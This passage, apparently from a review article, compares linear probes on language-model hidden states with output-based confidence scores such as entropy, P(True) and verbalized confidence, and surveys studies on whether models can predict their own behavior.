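a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + … = (a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + …) · h

The right-hand side has the same form as a linear probe, w·h, so a linear probe on h can express any weighted sum of logits. For example, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" equals the logarithm of p(Yes)/p(No). A probe needs labels to learn the direction for this difference, but the model's token vectors already give it without training. In practice, the reverse also holds. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, and as long as they span that space, any linear probe on h equals some weighted sum of logits.

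The usual confidence scores behave differently because they depend on whichever token has the highest logit. Suppose that only two tokens matter and that three questions give them the logits (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The top probability is 0.88 for the first two questions and 0.50 for the third, where the model is undecided. The third pair of logits is the average of the other two, so a linear probe must give the third question the average of its scores for the first two, and can't rank it below both. Entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is 0.37 for the first two questions and 0.69 for the third, and a linear probe can't rank the third above both for the same reason.

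A linear probe on the final layer can therefore miss uncertainty that entropy captures, even though entropy is computed from the same vector. A small neural network could approximate entropy from that vector. Most probes read earlier layers, where the relation is less direct because the remaining layers transform the state nonlinearly. When such a probe predicts better than entropy, the hidden state may contain information that doesn't reach the output. Alternatively, the probe may have found a weighted sum of logits that entropy ignores, in which case the information is also in the output.

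### Top probability, margin and entropy

The table shows an invented example with two multiple-choice questions. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and entropy is

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …)

| Question | A | B | C | D | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.18 |

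For question 1, the four terms of the entropy are 0.306, 0.368, 0.046 and 0.046, which sum to 0.77. Entropy would be 0 if one letter had all the probability and ln 4 = 1.39 if all four were equally likely. Top probability and entropy both indicate higher confidence on question 1, but margin indicates higher confidence on question 2, where no other letter's probability is close to the highest. Which score best predicts correctness depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes, so a study that reports only one of them may understate how much information about correctness the output probabilities contain.

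A raw score uses one of these numbers directly. A fitted predictor feeds one or more of them into a classifier trained on graded answers. With a single number, logistic regression can only stretch, shift or reverse the scale. Stretching and shifting do not change the order of the questions, so they do not change the AUROC, but shifting can greatly improve accuracy.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models judged whether a piece of evidence supports a conclusion, so the labels describe the prompt rather than the model's later success. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits had an AUROC of 0.887, but only half of the model's answers were right. In the main failure the paper describes, "yes" had the higher logit on every trial, so the model always answered yes. Moving the cutoff on the logit difference, which requires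 fitting one parameter, largely fixes this. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the logit difference had AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.980, and a probe on the hidden states had 0.989 at both sizes.

A raw logit difference can rank examples almost exactly backwards. When a 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for supported and "A" otherwise, the AUROC of its logit difference fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. A classifier fitted to the same logit difference would learn a negative weight and score about 0.97. A trained probe also learns the sign from labels, so comparing it with a raw score gives the probe an advantage that has nothing to do with the hidden state.

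### When the first token carries the answer

First-token probabilities are most informative when the first token determines the answer. In a multiple-choice test, that token should be a letter, but the model may write something else first. On 500 questions from MMLU, *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that one of the letters A to D was the most probable token on 387 questions for Qwen3-4B, 496 for Qwen3-8B and all 500 for Qwen3-14B. On the other 113 questions, a score that compares only the four letters leaves out the token Qwen3-4B was most likely to write.

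The same problem can push a baseline below chance. The default version of P(True) in the *LM-Polygraph* library reads the probability of "True" at a position where the model writes another token. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on TriviaQA, so wrong answers usually got higher scores than right ones. *Scoring the Wrong Question* instead starts the reply with "The possible answer is (", so that a label has to come next, and compares the labels' probabilities there. A study that used the library's default would have overstated a probe's advantage over P(True).

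First-token probabilities also work well for predicting refusals. If a model opens nearly all its refusals with the same few words, the probability of the first word is close to a direct estimate of the probability that it will refuse.

The first token of a long answer often carries little information about the answer's content. A model asked to explain something may start by repeating the subject's name, whether or not it can explain the subject accurately. A reasoning model usually begins with a fixed marker that opens its reasoning, so the first token is nearly certain for every question.

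Token probabilities a little later in the reasoning aren't much better. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) studied Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,500 competition math problems. Eight tokens into the reasoning, next-token entropy combined with the length so far had an AUROC of only 0.59, more than 0.21 below a probe on the hidden states. At about 32 tokens, the probe's lead was 0.39. The gap was similar early in the reasoning on Kirin's logic problems.

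David concludes that the model's internal state encodes whether it will succeed. This is hard to establish from the study's design because half of the problems came from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half, so knowing only which half a problem belongs to would give an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 across all problems, but 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. Solutions were also limited to 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so many of the failures may be unfinished solutions, and the probe may partly predict length. Entropy is a weak predictor here, but a classifier using the problem text would have been a stronger baseline.

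### Answering in one word

Asking for a shorter answer is a simple way to make the first token more informative. Seo and colleagues added the instruction "You must answer in only one word" to each question and read the probabilities of the first answer token.

The effect on the first token is easiest to see on the requests in Explain. For *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the Twilight series, Llama-3-8B normally starts by repeating the title. With the one-word instruction, its most probable first token is "Tw", the start of "Twilight", which it can produce only by recalling something about the book. On 2,152 such requests, the most probable first token came from the subject's own name 84.5% of the time with the normal prompt and 12.1% with the one-word prompt. (The paper's table has these two columns the other way round, but its text and its example agree on this reading.)

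Averaging over all the tokens of a longer answer is not a good substitute. In one of the paper's examples, the model scores "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" as an explanation of Obama. The first tokens get probabilities near zero, but after "Harry Potter and the", the rest of the title is almost certain, which raises the average even though the answer is absurd. On Mintaka, the correlation between average confidence and correctness fell as the average included more tokens.

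The confidence score is the mean of the n highest first-token probabilities, with n between 1 and 30. The researchers choose n on the training data, so the predictor has one fitted parameter, plus a cutoff when they measure accuracy. For a fixed n, ranking by this mean is the same as ranking by the total probability of the n most likely tokens. With n = 1, the score is the top probability. On Mintaka, the score's correlation with correctness peaked around n = 15. With n = 15, the score is high whenever the 15 most likely tokens hold most of the probability, even if it is spread evenly among them.

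The table shows the AUROC of this score, with and without the one-word instruction, and the AUROC of the hidden-state probe. The modified question sets are the ones used earlier to reduce shortcuts.

| Question set | 8B, normal | 8B, one word | 8B probe | 70B, normal | 70B, one word | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.771 | 0.694 | 0.736 | 0.764 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numbers | 0.646 | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.672 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
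| Mintaka, the same and new domains | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.725 | 0.710 |
| HotpotQA | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.806 | 0.733 | 0.741 | 0.744 |
| HotpotQA, no two-way choices | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.694 |
| ParaRel | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.899 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 | 0.599 | 0.745 | 0.687 |
| Explain | 0.495 | 0.629 | 0.847 | 0.490 | 0.572 | 0.837 |
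| Explain, new domains | 0.506 | 0.623 | 0.686 | 0.468 | 0.595 | 0.666 |

One-word confidence beats the probe in six of the 18 comparisons. These six come from three modified sets with short answers, each tested with both models. The smallest lead, 0.006 on HotpotQA with the 8B model, could easily be due to chance. The leads on ParaRel's new domains, 0.028 and 0.059, are based on thousands of questions but only one split of the domains into training and test.

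The ranking is very different on the original ParaRel, where the probe leads by 0.196 with the 8B model. Most of that lead probably comes from information in the questions, since the text classifier behind the AQE also beats one-word confidence there, by 0.826 to 0.692. A single confidence number doesn't identify a question's domain, so a predictor that uses only that number can't exploit the large differences in success rate between domains, but it also doesn't rely on them when the domains change.

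Confidence depends on the model's token vectors as well as the hidden state. These vectors are the same for every question, so they can't give confidence more information than the probe has, although Seo and colleagues suggest they do. They provide a way of reading the state that the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. A probe has to learn its own from a few thousand graded answers, and it may pick up patterns that hold only for the training domains.

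Confidence depends partly on the question, so the researchers go too far when they also treat it as almost purely information about the model. A yes-or-no question limits the plausible first tokens whatever the model knows, and a famous subject is likely to raise any model's confidence.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of using output probabilities instead of hidden states. One-word confidence and the probe differ in both, and the paper reports no result for a probe trained only on hidden states from the one-word prompt. With the normal prompt, the probe beats confidence in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The one-word instruction therefore clearly makes the output more informative, but it may do the same for the hidden state. If the labels come from ordinary answers, as the paper's single set of success rates per question set suggests, the one-word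 score also requires a second pass over the prompt.

On Explain, the model's confidence under the normal prompt is no better than chance. Instructing the model to answer in one word helps, but the probe still performs much better, even on new domains. A one-word answer can show whether the model recalls what *Breaking Dawn* is, but a long explanation gives it many more chances to make a mistake.

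### Entropy against a probe on physics problems

Few studies put a confidence interval on the difference between a probe and an output baseline. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did so in *Confidence Without Cause*, for an unusual target. They predicted whether irrelevant details in a physics problem would destabilize Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence, rather than whether the model would solve the problem.

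One of their problems is to calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the prompt also gives the laboratory's floor area, 10 square meters. Three other versions change only the floor area, to 20, 40 and 80. The model correctly answers 36 joules every time, but the log-probability of that answer falls by 1.03 from the first version to the last, so its probability drops to about a third of its original value. The researchers built 155 such families of four prompts and used a computer algebra system to prove that the changed detail can't affect the answer. They call a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer falls by at least 0.5 from the first version to any other.

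Their main comparison uses 135 families, 70 of them sensitive. They averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over each family's four versions. To predict whether a family was sensitive, they trained a probe on the other 134 families and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every family. For the entropy baseline, they fitted a classifier to the same sensitivity labels, using only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as input.

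| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity, layer 18 | 0.760 |
| The same kind of probe on a single version, layer 16 | 0.747 |
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 |
| Nine output and text features combined | 0.705 |
| TF-IDF | 0.651 |

The probe leads fitted entropy by 0.033. To estimate how much of this lead could be due to chance, Mishra and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of 135 families with replacement and scored both predictors on each. In the middle 95% of samples, the probe's lead ranged from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data are compatible with a clear advantage for the probe or a moderate one for entropy. The probe was ahead in 72% of the samples. Its score also comes from the best of 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for that selection.

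Neither predictor is better on all of the other measures. The probe has a lower Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), at 0.204 against 0.214 for entropy, but entropy's probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies on average. When both predictors wrongly flag 10% of the stable families, entropy misses 64.3% of the sensitive ones and the probe misses 71.4%. Entropy would be slightly better as an alarm at that setting, but neither would be good because both miss most of the sensitive families.

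The nine-feature baseline scores below entropy alone, even though one of its features measures entropy. With so few families, adding inputs can make a classifier worse because it fits accidental patterns. A weak combined baseline therefore doesn't show that the output contains little predictive information.

The result may also favor entropy more than a study of correctness would, because the label is itself a change in an output probability. However, the probe trained on correctness predicts sensitivity as well as the probe trained to predict sensitivity. Both probes may largely be detecting whether a problem is hard for the model.

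Mishra and colleagues seem right that other probe studies should take into account how much a probe's lead depends on the baseline. The probe leads TF-IDF by 0.11, which looks substantial, but its lead shrinks to 0.03, and may not exist, when the baseline is a fitted version of a number that the model computes anyway.

### Judging an answer that is already in the prompt

Two further studies compare hidden states with output probabilities when the prompt contains a proposed answer. They test whether the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which is a different task from predicting whether it will answer correctly.

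*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* gave four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters a medical exam question and an answer, and asked, "Is this answer medically correct? Respond with Yes or No." The probe read the hidden state at the end of this prompt, after training on the right and wrong answers to 400 questions. The strongest output baseline, the study's version of P(True), read the first-token distribution at the same point:

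P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.77 across four writing styles, depending on the model. The probe beat it by 0.05 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 for Gemma-3-4B, tied with it for Llama-3-8B, and came within 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B. P(True) depends only on the difference between two logits, so it is equivalent to a linear probe on the final layer whose direction comes from the model's own weights. For the two larger models, this direction worked about as well as one learned from 800 labeled examples.

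Even the tie may overstate the probe's performance, because the study reports results from the layer that scored best on the test questions. P(True) and the probe both need only a single forward pass, before the model generates any token, because the first-token logits come from the same pass that the probe uses. The study nevertheless describes this as the one advantage the probe retains.

The probe beat a second baseline, the average entropy over up to 20 generated tokens, by 0.13 to 0.31. Entropy scored close to chance, and as low as 0.46 for Llama-3-8B. This is expected if the generated text was again a yes-or-no verdict. A model has low entropy whether it is sure the proposed answer is right or sure it is wrong, so entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones, which is the distinction the label records.

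Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied the same question on multiple-choice tests in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*. The paper has two versions with nearly opposite conclusions, which show how much the answer depends on the output baseline. *Correctness Is a Direction* reports that hidden states pick the right option far more often than the model's probabilities do. The other version, which appears to be a revision of the first, adds the answer "Mostly Not" to its title, covers more models and uses a stronger baseline.

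The method is the same in both. The researchers take 50 labeled questions, record a hidden state for each question paired with a right or wrong answer, and subtract the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states. For a new question, they choose the option whose state lies furthest along that direction.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two ways of scoring a multiple-choice question, and the baselines rely on both. In cloze scoring, the researcher appends each option to the question separately and measures the probability the model assigns to the option's words. This method can favor an option because its wording is common, and the model can't compare the options because they never appear together. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists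 all the options as A, B, C and so on, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest probability.

| | Five-model version | Twelve-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1 to 8 billion parameters | 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters |
| Output baseline | Cloze | Cloze and lettered |
| Direction against cloze, knowledge questions | Ahead by 10 to 32 points on ARC-Challenge | Ahead in 34 of 36 comparisons |
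| Direction against the best lettered baseline, knowledge questions | Not reported | Behind in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points |
| Direction against the output, TruthfulQA | Ahead by 38 to 52 points | Ahead in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points |
| Directions from different knowledge tests | Weakly aligned | In agreement |

The 32-point gain comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which got 48% on ARC-Challenge with cloze scoring and 80% with the direction. In the twelve-model version, the direction still usually beats cloze scoring, so the original measurement was probably sound. But when the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter, every model's output beats the direction on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU. The direction was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind when it used 200 labeled questions instead of 50. Armstrong and colleagues have changed their conclusion and now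 describe the direction as a readout of the model's own decision.

The lettered baseline may have its own advantage. In the five-model version, the direction scored each answer from a prompt that left out the alternatives. If the researchers kept that format, the lettered output drew on more information than the hidden states did, and a direction applied to a prompt with all the options might perform closer to the lettered baseline. The comparison rules out the claim that these hidden states outperform the best use of the output, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain less information.

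TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the exception. In the five-model version of their paper, Armstrong and colleagues attributed the direction's large lead there to a contrast between well-calibrated and overconfident answers. In the twelve-model version, they found that a direction computed from the answers alone keeps 96% of the accuracy. That direction also separates true statements from false ones without further training. They therefore attribute most of the lead to something in the answer's text that marks it as true. The lead disappears for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which suggests that larger models use this information in their output.

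None of this is available to a predictor whose only input is the question. A probe on the prompt-final state has no proposed answer to check, and its label depends on what the model goes on to write. The five-model version also tested the direction on answers a model wrote itself. The model generated five answers to each TriviaQA question, and the researchers used the direction to choose one. The chosen answers were right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most likely answer, although at least one of the five was right for 46.7% of the questions.

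## Asking the model how confident it is

Many commercial services don't return token probabilities, but any user can ask a model how confident it is. Users can rank questions by this reply, called verbalized confidence, without access to the model's internals or any graded answers. How it compares with a probe depends on when users ask, how they word the request, and how fine-grained the replies are.

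### Three ways to ask

| Procedure | Sample prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | How confident are you that you can answer correctly "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" | The percentage the model writes |
| Asking with or after the answer | In which country is the city of Hungerford located? After your answer, state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. | The percentage the model writes after its answer |
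| P(True) | Question: In which country is the city of Hungerford located? Proposed answer: United Kingdom. Is the proposed answer True or False? | The probability of "True" as the next token |

The wording for asking the model how confident it is before it answers comes from *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), and the request to rate an answer comes from *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026).

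Asking the model for its confidence before it answers is the only procedure that matches the information and timing of a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In the other procedures, the model already has an answer to judge. According to Cacioli's summary, Kumaran and colleagues found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence comes from information stored at positions next to its answer. Those positions don't exist yet when a probe reads the end of the question.

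Reasoning models may solve the task in hidden reasoning before they state how confident they are. To prevent this, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) set the reasoning budget to zero when asking models to predict their success on single-step coding tasks.

P(True) also tests whether a model can judge answers, whereas P(IK), a trained predictor, concerns what the model itself can answer. Kadavath and colleagues, who introduced both, point out that whether a proposed answer is correct is a fact about the world, even if the model wrote the answer. In their set-up, the model couldn't tell its own text from text someone else had supplied.

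Researchers compute P(True) in different ways. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and compares the total with the corresponding total for "False". Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had no access to token probabilities, so their "P(True)" is a number that the model generates as text in a second call.

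### A direction learned on trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared a probe with confidence that the model states before answering. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they used a difference of averages instead of logistic regression: w is the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly minus the average for those it got wrong. With m as the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new question is

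score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

which measures how far its hidden state h lies toward the "correct" side. The researchers chose the layer and learned the direction on TriviaQA, then applied the same direction to five other question sets.

They also trained two black-box classifiers on the same TriviaQA labels. The classifiers' only input was an OpenAI embedding of the question, of the kind Pacchiardi and colleagues used. One was a logistic regression, and the other combined many small decision trees, which can learn nonlinear patterns. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

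| Question set | Direction | Stated confidence | Embedding, logistic regression | Embedding, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Notable People (years of birth) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Cities (which country a city is in) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Medals (Olympic winners) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Math operations (such as 531 times 955) | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
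| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The direction beats stated confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, though in some of these stated confidence is a weak baseline. Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence has an AUROC within 0.002 of 0.5 on four of the sets, which suggests that the model gave nearly the same reply to every question. The paper lists it without the "Instruct" label, so it is probably a base model with no training in following instructions. But Llama 3.3 70B Instruct can follow instructions, and the direction still beats its stated confidence by 0.105 to 0.246 AUROC on the four factual sets.

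Yet two of the three exceptions come from the same model. Its stated confidence scored 0.913 on math operations and 0.598 on GSM8K, while the direction scored 0.835 and 0.499. The direction came from layer 76 of 80, which was the best layer for trivia. At layer 32, it would have scored 0.979 on math operations and 0.625 on GSM8K, ahead of stated confidence on both, but knowing that this layer is better requires graded answers from these datasets.

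On TriviaQA itself, the decision trees beat the direction for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11. They were the best predictor in the study for familiar kinds of questions, even though they did not use the model's hidden states. The paper's main table omits their results because it shows only the logistic regression, which the paper describes as the better of the two classifiers.

The direction's advantage appears on new kinds of questions, where a direction learned on trivia predicts success better than a text classifier learned on trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information about the model's own competence that the question's embedding lacks, which is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. A text classifier can't learn from trivia that multiplying three-digit numbers is harder than adding 5 and 2, but it probably could from a few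 hundred graded arithmetic questions. The direction may also measure how hard a question is for all models, since Ashuach and colleagues found that other models' hidden states predict a model's success on TriviaQA about as well as its own do.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions although the prompt asked for an answer. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, and those questions had the lowest scores along the direction. Part of the direction's AUROC may therefore come from predicting when a model will decline to answer. Unlike stated confidence, the direction requires graded answers, but 160 were enough for robust performance.

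On GSM8K, no method predicted success well. The direction's scores ranged from 0.499 to 0.601, and only from 0.548 to 0.678 even at the best layer for each model. The example solutions in the prompt gave a final number without any working, and the models solved 11% to 44% of the problems.

The trivia direction's weak result on word problems seems to be mainly a failure of transfer, not a lack of information in the hidden state. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of the problems correctly, against 50% for the trivia direction. (These must be averages of the accuracies on solved and unsolved problems, since always predicting failure would be right on up to 89% of all problems.) In the comparison by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a probe trained on math problems had an AUROC of 0.76 on GSM8K.

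### The rating and the state behind it

A probe usually reads hidden states from a different prompt than the one that asks the model to rate its confidence. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, removed this difference by reading the hidden state at the end of the rating prompt. The study covers 1,800 questions in each of the factual, mathematical and logical domains.

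When five open models rated their confidence before answering, their ratings had average AUROCs of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.59 on math and 0.56 on logic. Probes trained on 60% of the questions and tested on the rest scored 0.11, 0.05 and 0.09 higher. Ratings given after the answer were usually better, but probes on the later hidden states still scored 0.07 to 0.15 higher. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.73 when asked before answering. Their ratings on logic were worse when they were asked after answering.

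Kale interprets the gap as confidence information that the model encodes but doesn't express. That is plausible, because the probe reads the state from which the model starts to write its rating. However, the probe learned from about a thousand graded answers and the rating used none, so the probe could have learned which topics the model does badly on, which is question-side information.

### Ties near the top of the scale

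Models tend to overstate their chances of being correct. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Overconfidence alone doesn't lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the ratings. Barkan and colleagues tested models on 1,140 coding tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance.

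The ranking gets worse when a model gives most questions the same high confidence rating. For example, a model might answer four questions correctly and four wrongly, and its confidence ratings could be exact or rounded to the nearest five.

| Ratings | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 97, 96, 96, 94 | 95, 93, 93, 70 | 0.94 |
| Rounded | 95, 95, 95, 95 | 95, 95, 95, 70 | 0.63 |

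There are 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The exact ratings put 15 of them in the right order. After rounding, 12 pairs tie and count half each, and only the four pairs with the 70 are still in the right order, so the AUROC is (4 + 6) / 16 = 0.625. In general, if a share t of the pairs tie and A is the AUROC among the remaining pairs,

AUROC = (1 − t) × A + t × 0.5

The more pairs tie, the closer the AUROC is to 0.5, however good A is. If 92% of correct answers and 92% of wrong answers got the same rating, 85% of the pairs would tie and the AUROC could not exceed 0.58.

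Real ratings are close to this. Cacioli gave 524 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. An AUROC can exceed 0.58 because 95 and 100 are still different ratings, and because a model may give its few low ratings mostly to wrong answers.

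*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset, the model used only eight different confidence ratings and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

They broke the ties using the probability of each digit. Suppose the model writes "95", where the first digit had an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second was certain to be 5. The weighted average is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 5 = 93. This method gave at least 630 different values on each of four classification sets. It also made the ratings more useful for deciding which answers to reject. For the remaining SST-2 answers to be at least 98% accurate, a user had to reject 39.7% of answers with the plain ratings and 28.1% with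 the weighted ones.

The digit probabilities separated answers that had the same rating, but they raised the average AUROC on the four sets only from 0.661 to 0.670. Ties therefore explain little of the weak ranking here, though they can lower AUROC a lot.

### Changes in wording

A second problem is that the same answer can get a different confidence rating when the request changes. Meyer and colleagues kept 99 TriviaQA answers fixed and asked for confidence twice more, once by rewording the question and once by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. For Claude Sonnet 5, the AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.927 with one wording and 0.909 with the other. For the other model, DeepSeek Flash, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944.

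P(True) can be just as sensitive to wording. In Phalod's tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA, asking the model to audit an answer gave an AUROC of 0.620, and asking whether the answer was correct gave 0.548. The probability of the chosen option, which requires no second prompt, gave 0.611, so the second prompt helped slightly with the audit wording and hurt with the other.

Some ways of asking for confidence fail. Cacioli also asked the models to choose one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 59% to 76% before. Cacioli told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" but didn't tell them to answer first, so they may have returned only a category.

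A model can give different confidence ratings in response to the same request. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) asked for ratings on the same questions repeatedly. Claude's ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.021 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 0.127 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A single GPQA rating of 0.80 could therefore easily have been 0.70 or 0.90.

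Overconfidence changes less than the ranking does when the request is reworded. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* used a differently worded request, average confidence stayed above accuracy for all five models, and the gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 0.10 for four of them.

### High scores and small samples

Verbalized confidence can also perform very well. Meyer and colleagues, who also tested agreement among repeated answers, found AUROCs of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 when the models stated their confidence together with the answer. Cacioli found far lower scores on questions from the same source.

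Each model answered only 99 questions, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Claude eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors determines a ninth of its AUROC, so if the model had rated one error above all its correct answers instead of below them, the score would have dropped by 0.11. The researchers call their intervals descriptive because there were so few errors.

Careful grading may explain some of the difference. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Claude's were correct. When the grader marks a correct answer wrong, a high confidence rating for that answer looks like overconfidence, which makes stated confidence seem less reliable than it is. Correcting three or four labels makes a large difference here because the sample contains so few errors.

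Better models may also give better confidence ratings, but the evidence is mixed. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* tested six combinations of model and question set and found that stated confidence tended to predict correctness better where accuracy was higher, though six cases are too few to rule out chance. Its example of a strong result is an AUROC of 0.751 for Gemini on medical questions. Barkan and colleagues, who asked models for their confidence before they attempted the task, found no general improvement in newer and larger models, although Claude models did improve.

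Some other good results depend on the choice of baseline. On the four classification sets, Qwen3-32B's plain ratings had an average AUROC of 0.661, against 0.623 for the probability of the label it chose. On ARC-Challenge, Phalod found that Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) reached 0.886, against 0.555 for the average log-probability of the chosen option's words. But 0.555 is a very weak baseline, and Phalod found that the total log-probability, which comes from the same pass, was often better. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, P(True) fell to 0.363 on TruthfulQA, well below chance.

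None of these high scores comes from asking first, so they are not directly comparable with the scores of a prompt-final probe.

### Whether a self-report depends on the model itself

A confidence rating could be accurate even if the model has no special access to its own state. A model can recognize that a question is obscure, just as an outside reader can. In Cacioli's study, the average rating of the seven models followed the difficulty of the question, with a rank correlation of 0.50, as one would expect if the ratings largely reflected information from the question.

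Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for special access by asking models to predict their own behavior. For example, a model might have to predict the second character of its reply if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. The table shows accuracy on kinds of tasks that were not in the training data.

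| Target | Target predicts itself | Other model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model is better at predicting itself, so the result can't be due to one model being the better predictor overall. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%, although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behavior.

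Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, computing the word it would write and then extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character, since they can't compute a long reply in one pass. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from the user (74.5% accuracy for Llama and 76.5% for GPT-4o).

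Correctness is harder to predict by self-simulation because, as Binder and colleagues note, computing an answer in advance doesn't show whether it is true. The model could use the answer's probability as a guide, but an observer can read that directly from the output. This may be why the self-advantage is 13 to 17 points here, while Xiao and colleagues found hardly any when models predicted whether answers would be correct.

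Similarity between models may also explain the self-advantage. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage on itself is no larger than this similarity would predict. Without special training, the advantage can disappear. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behavior and asked them to predict how they would act. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 when it was given the same records.

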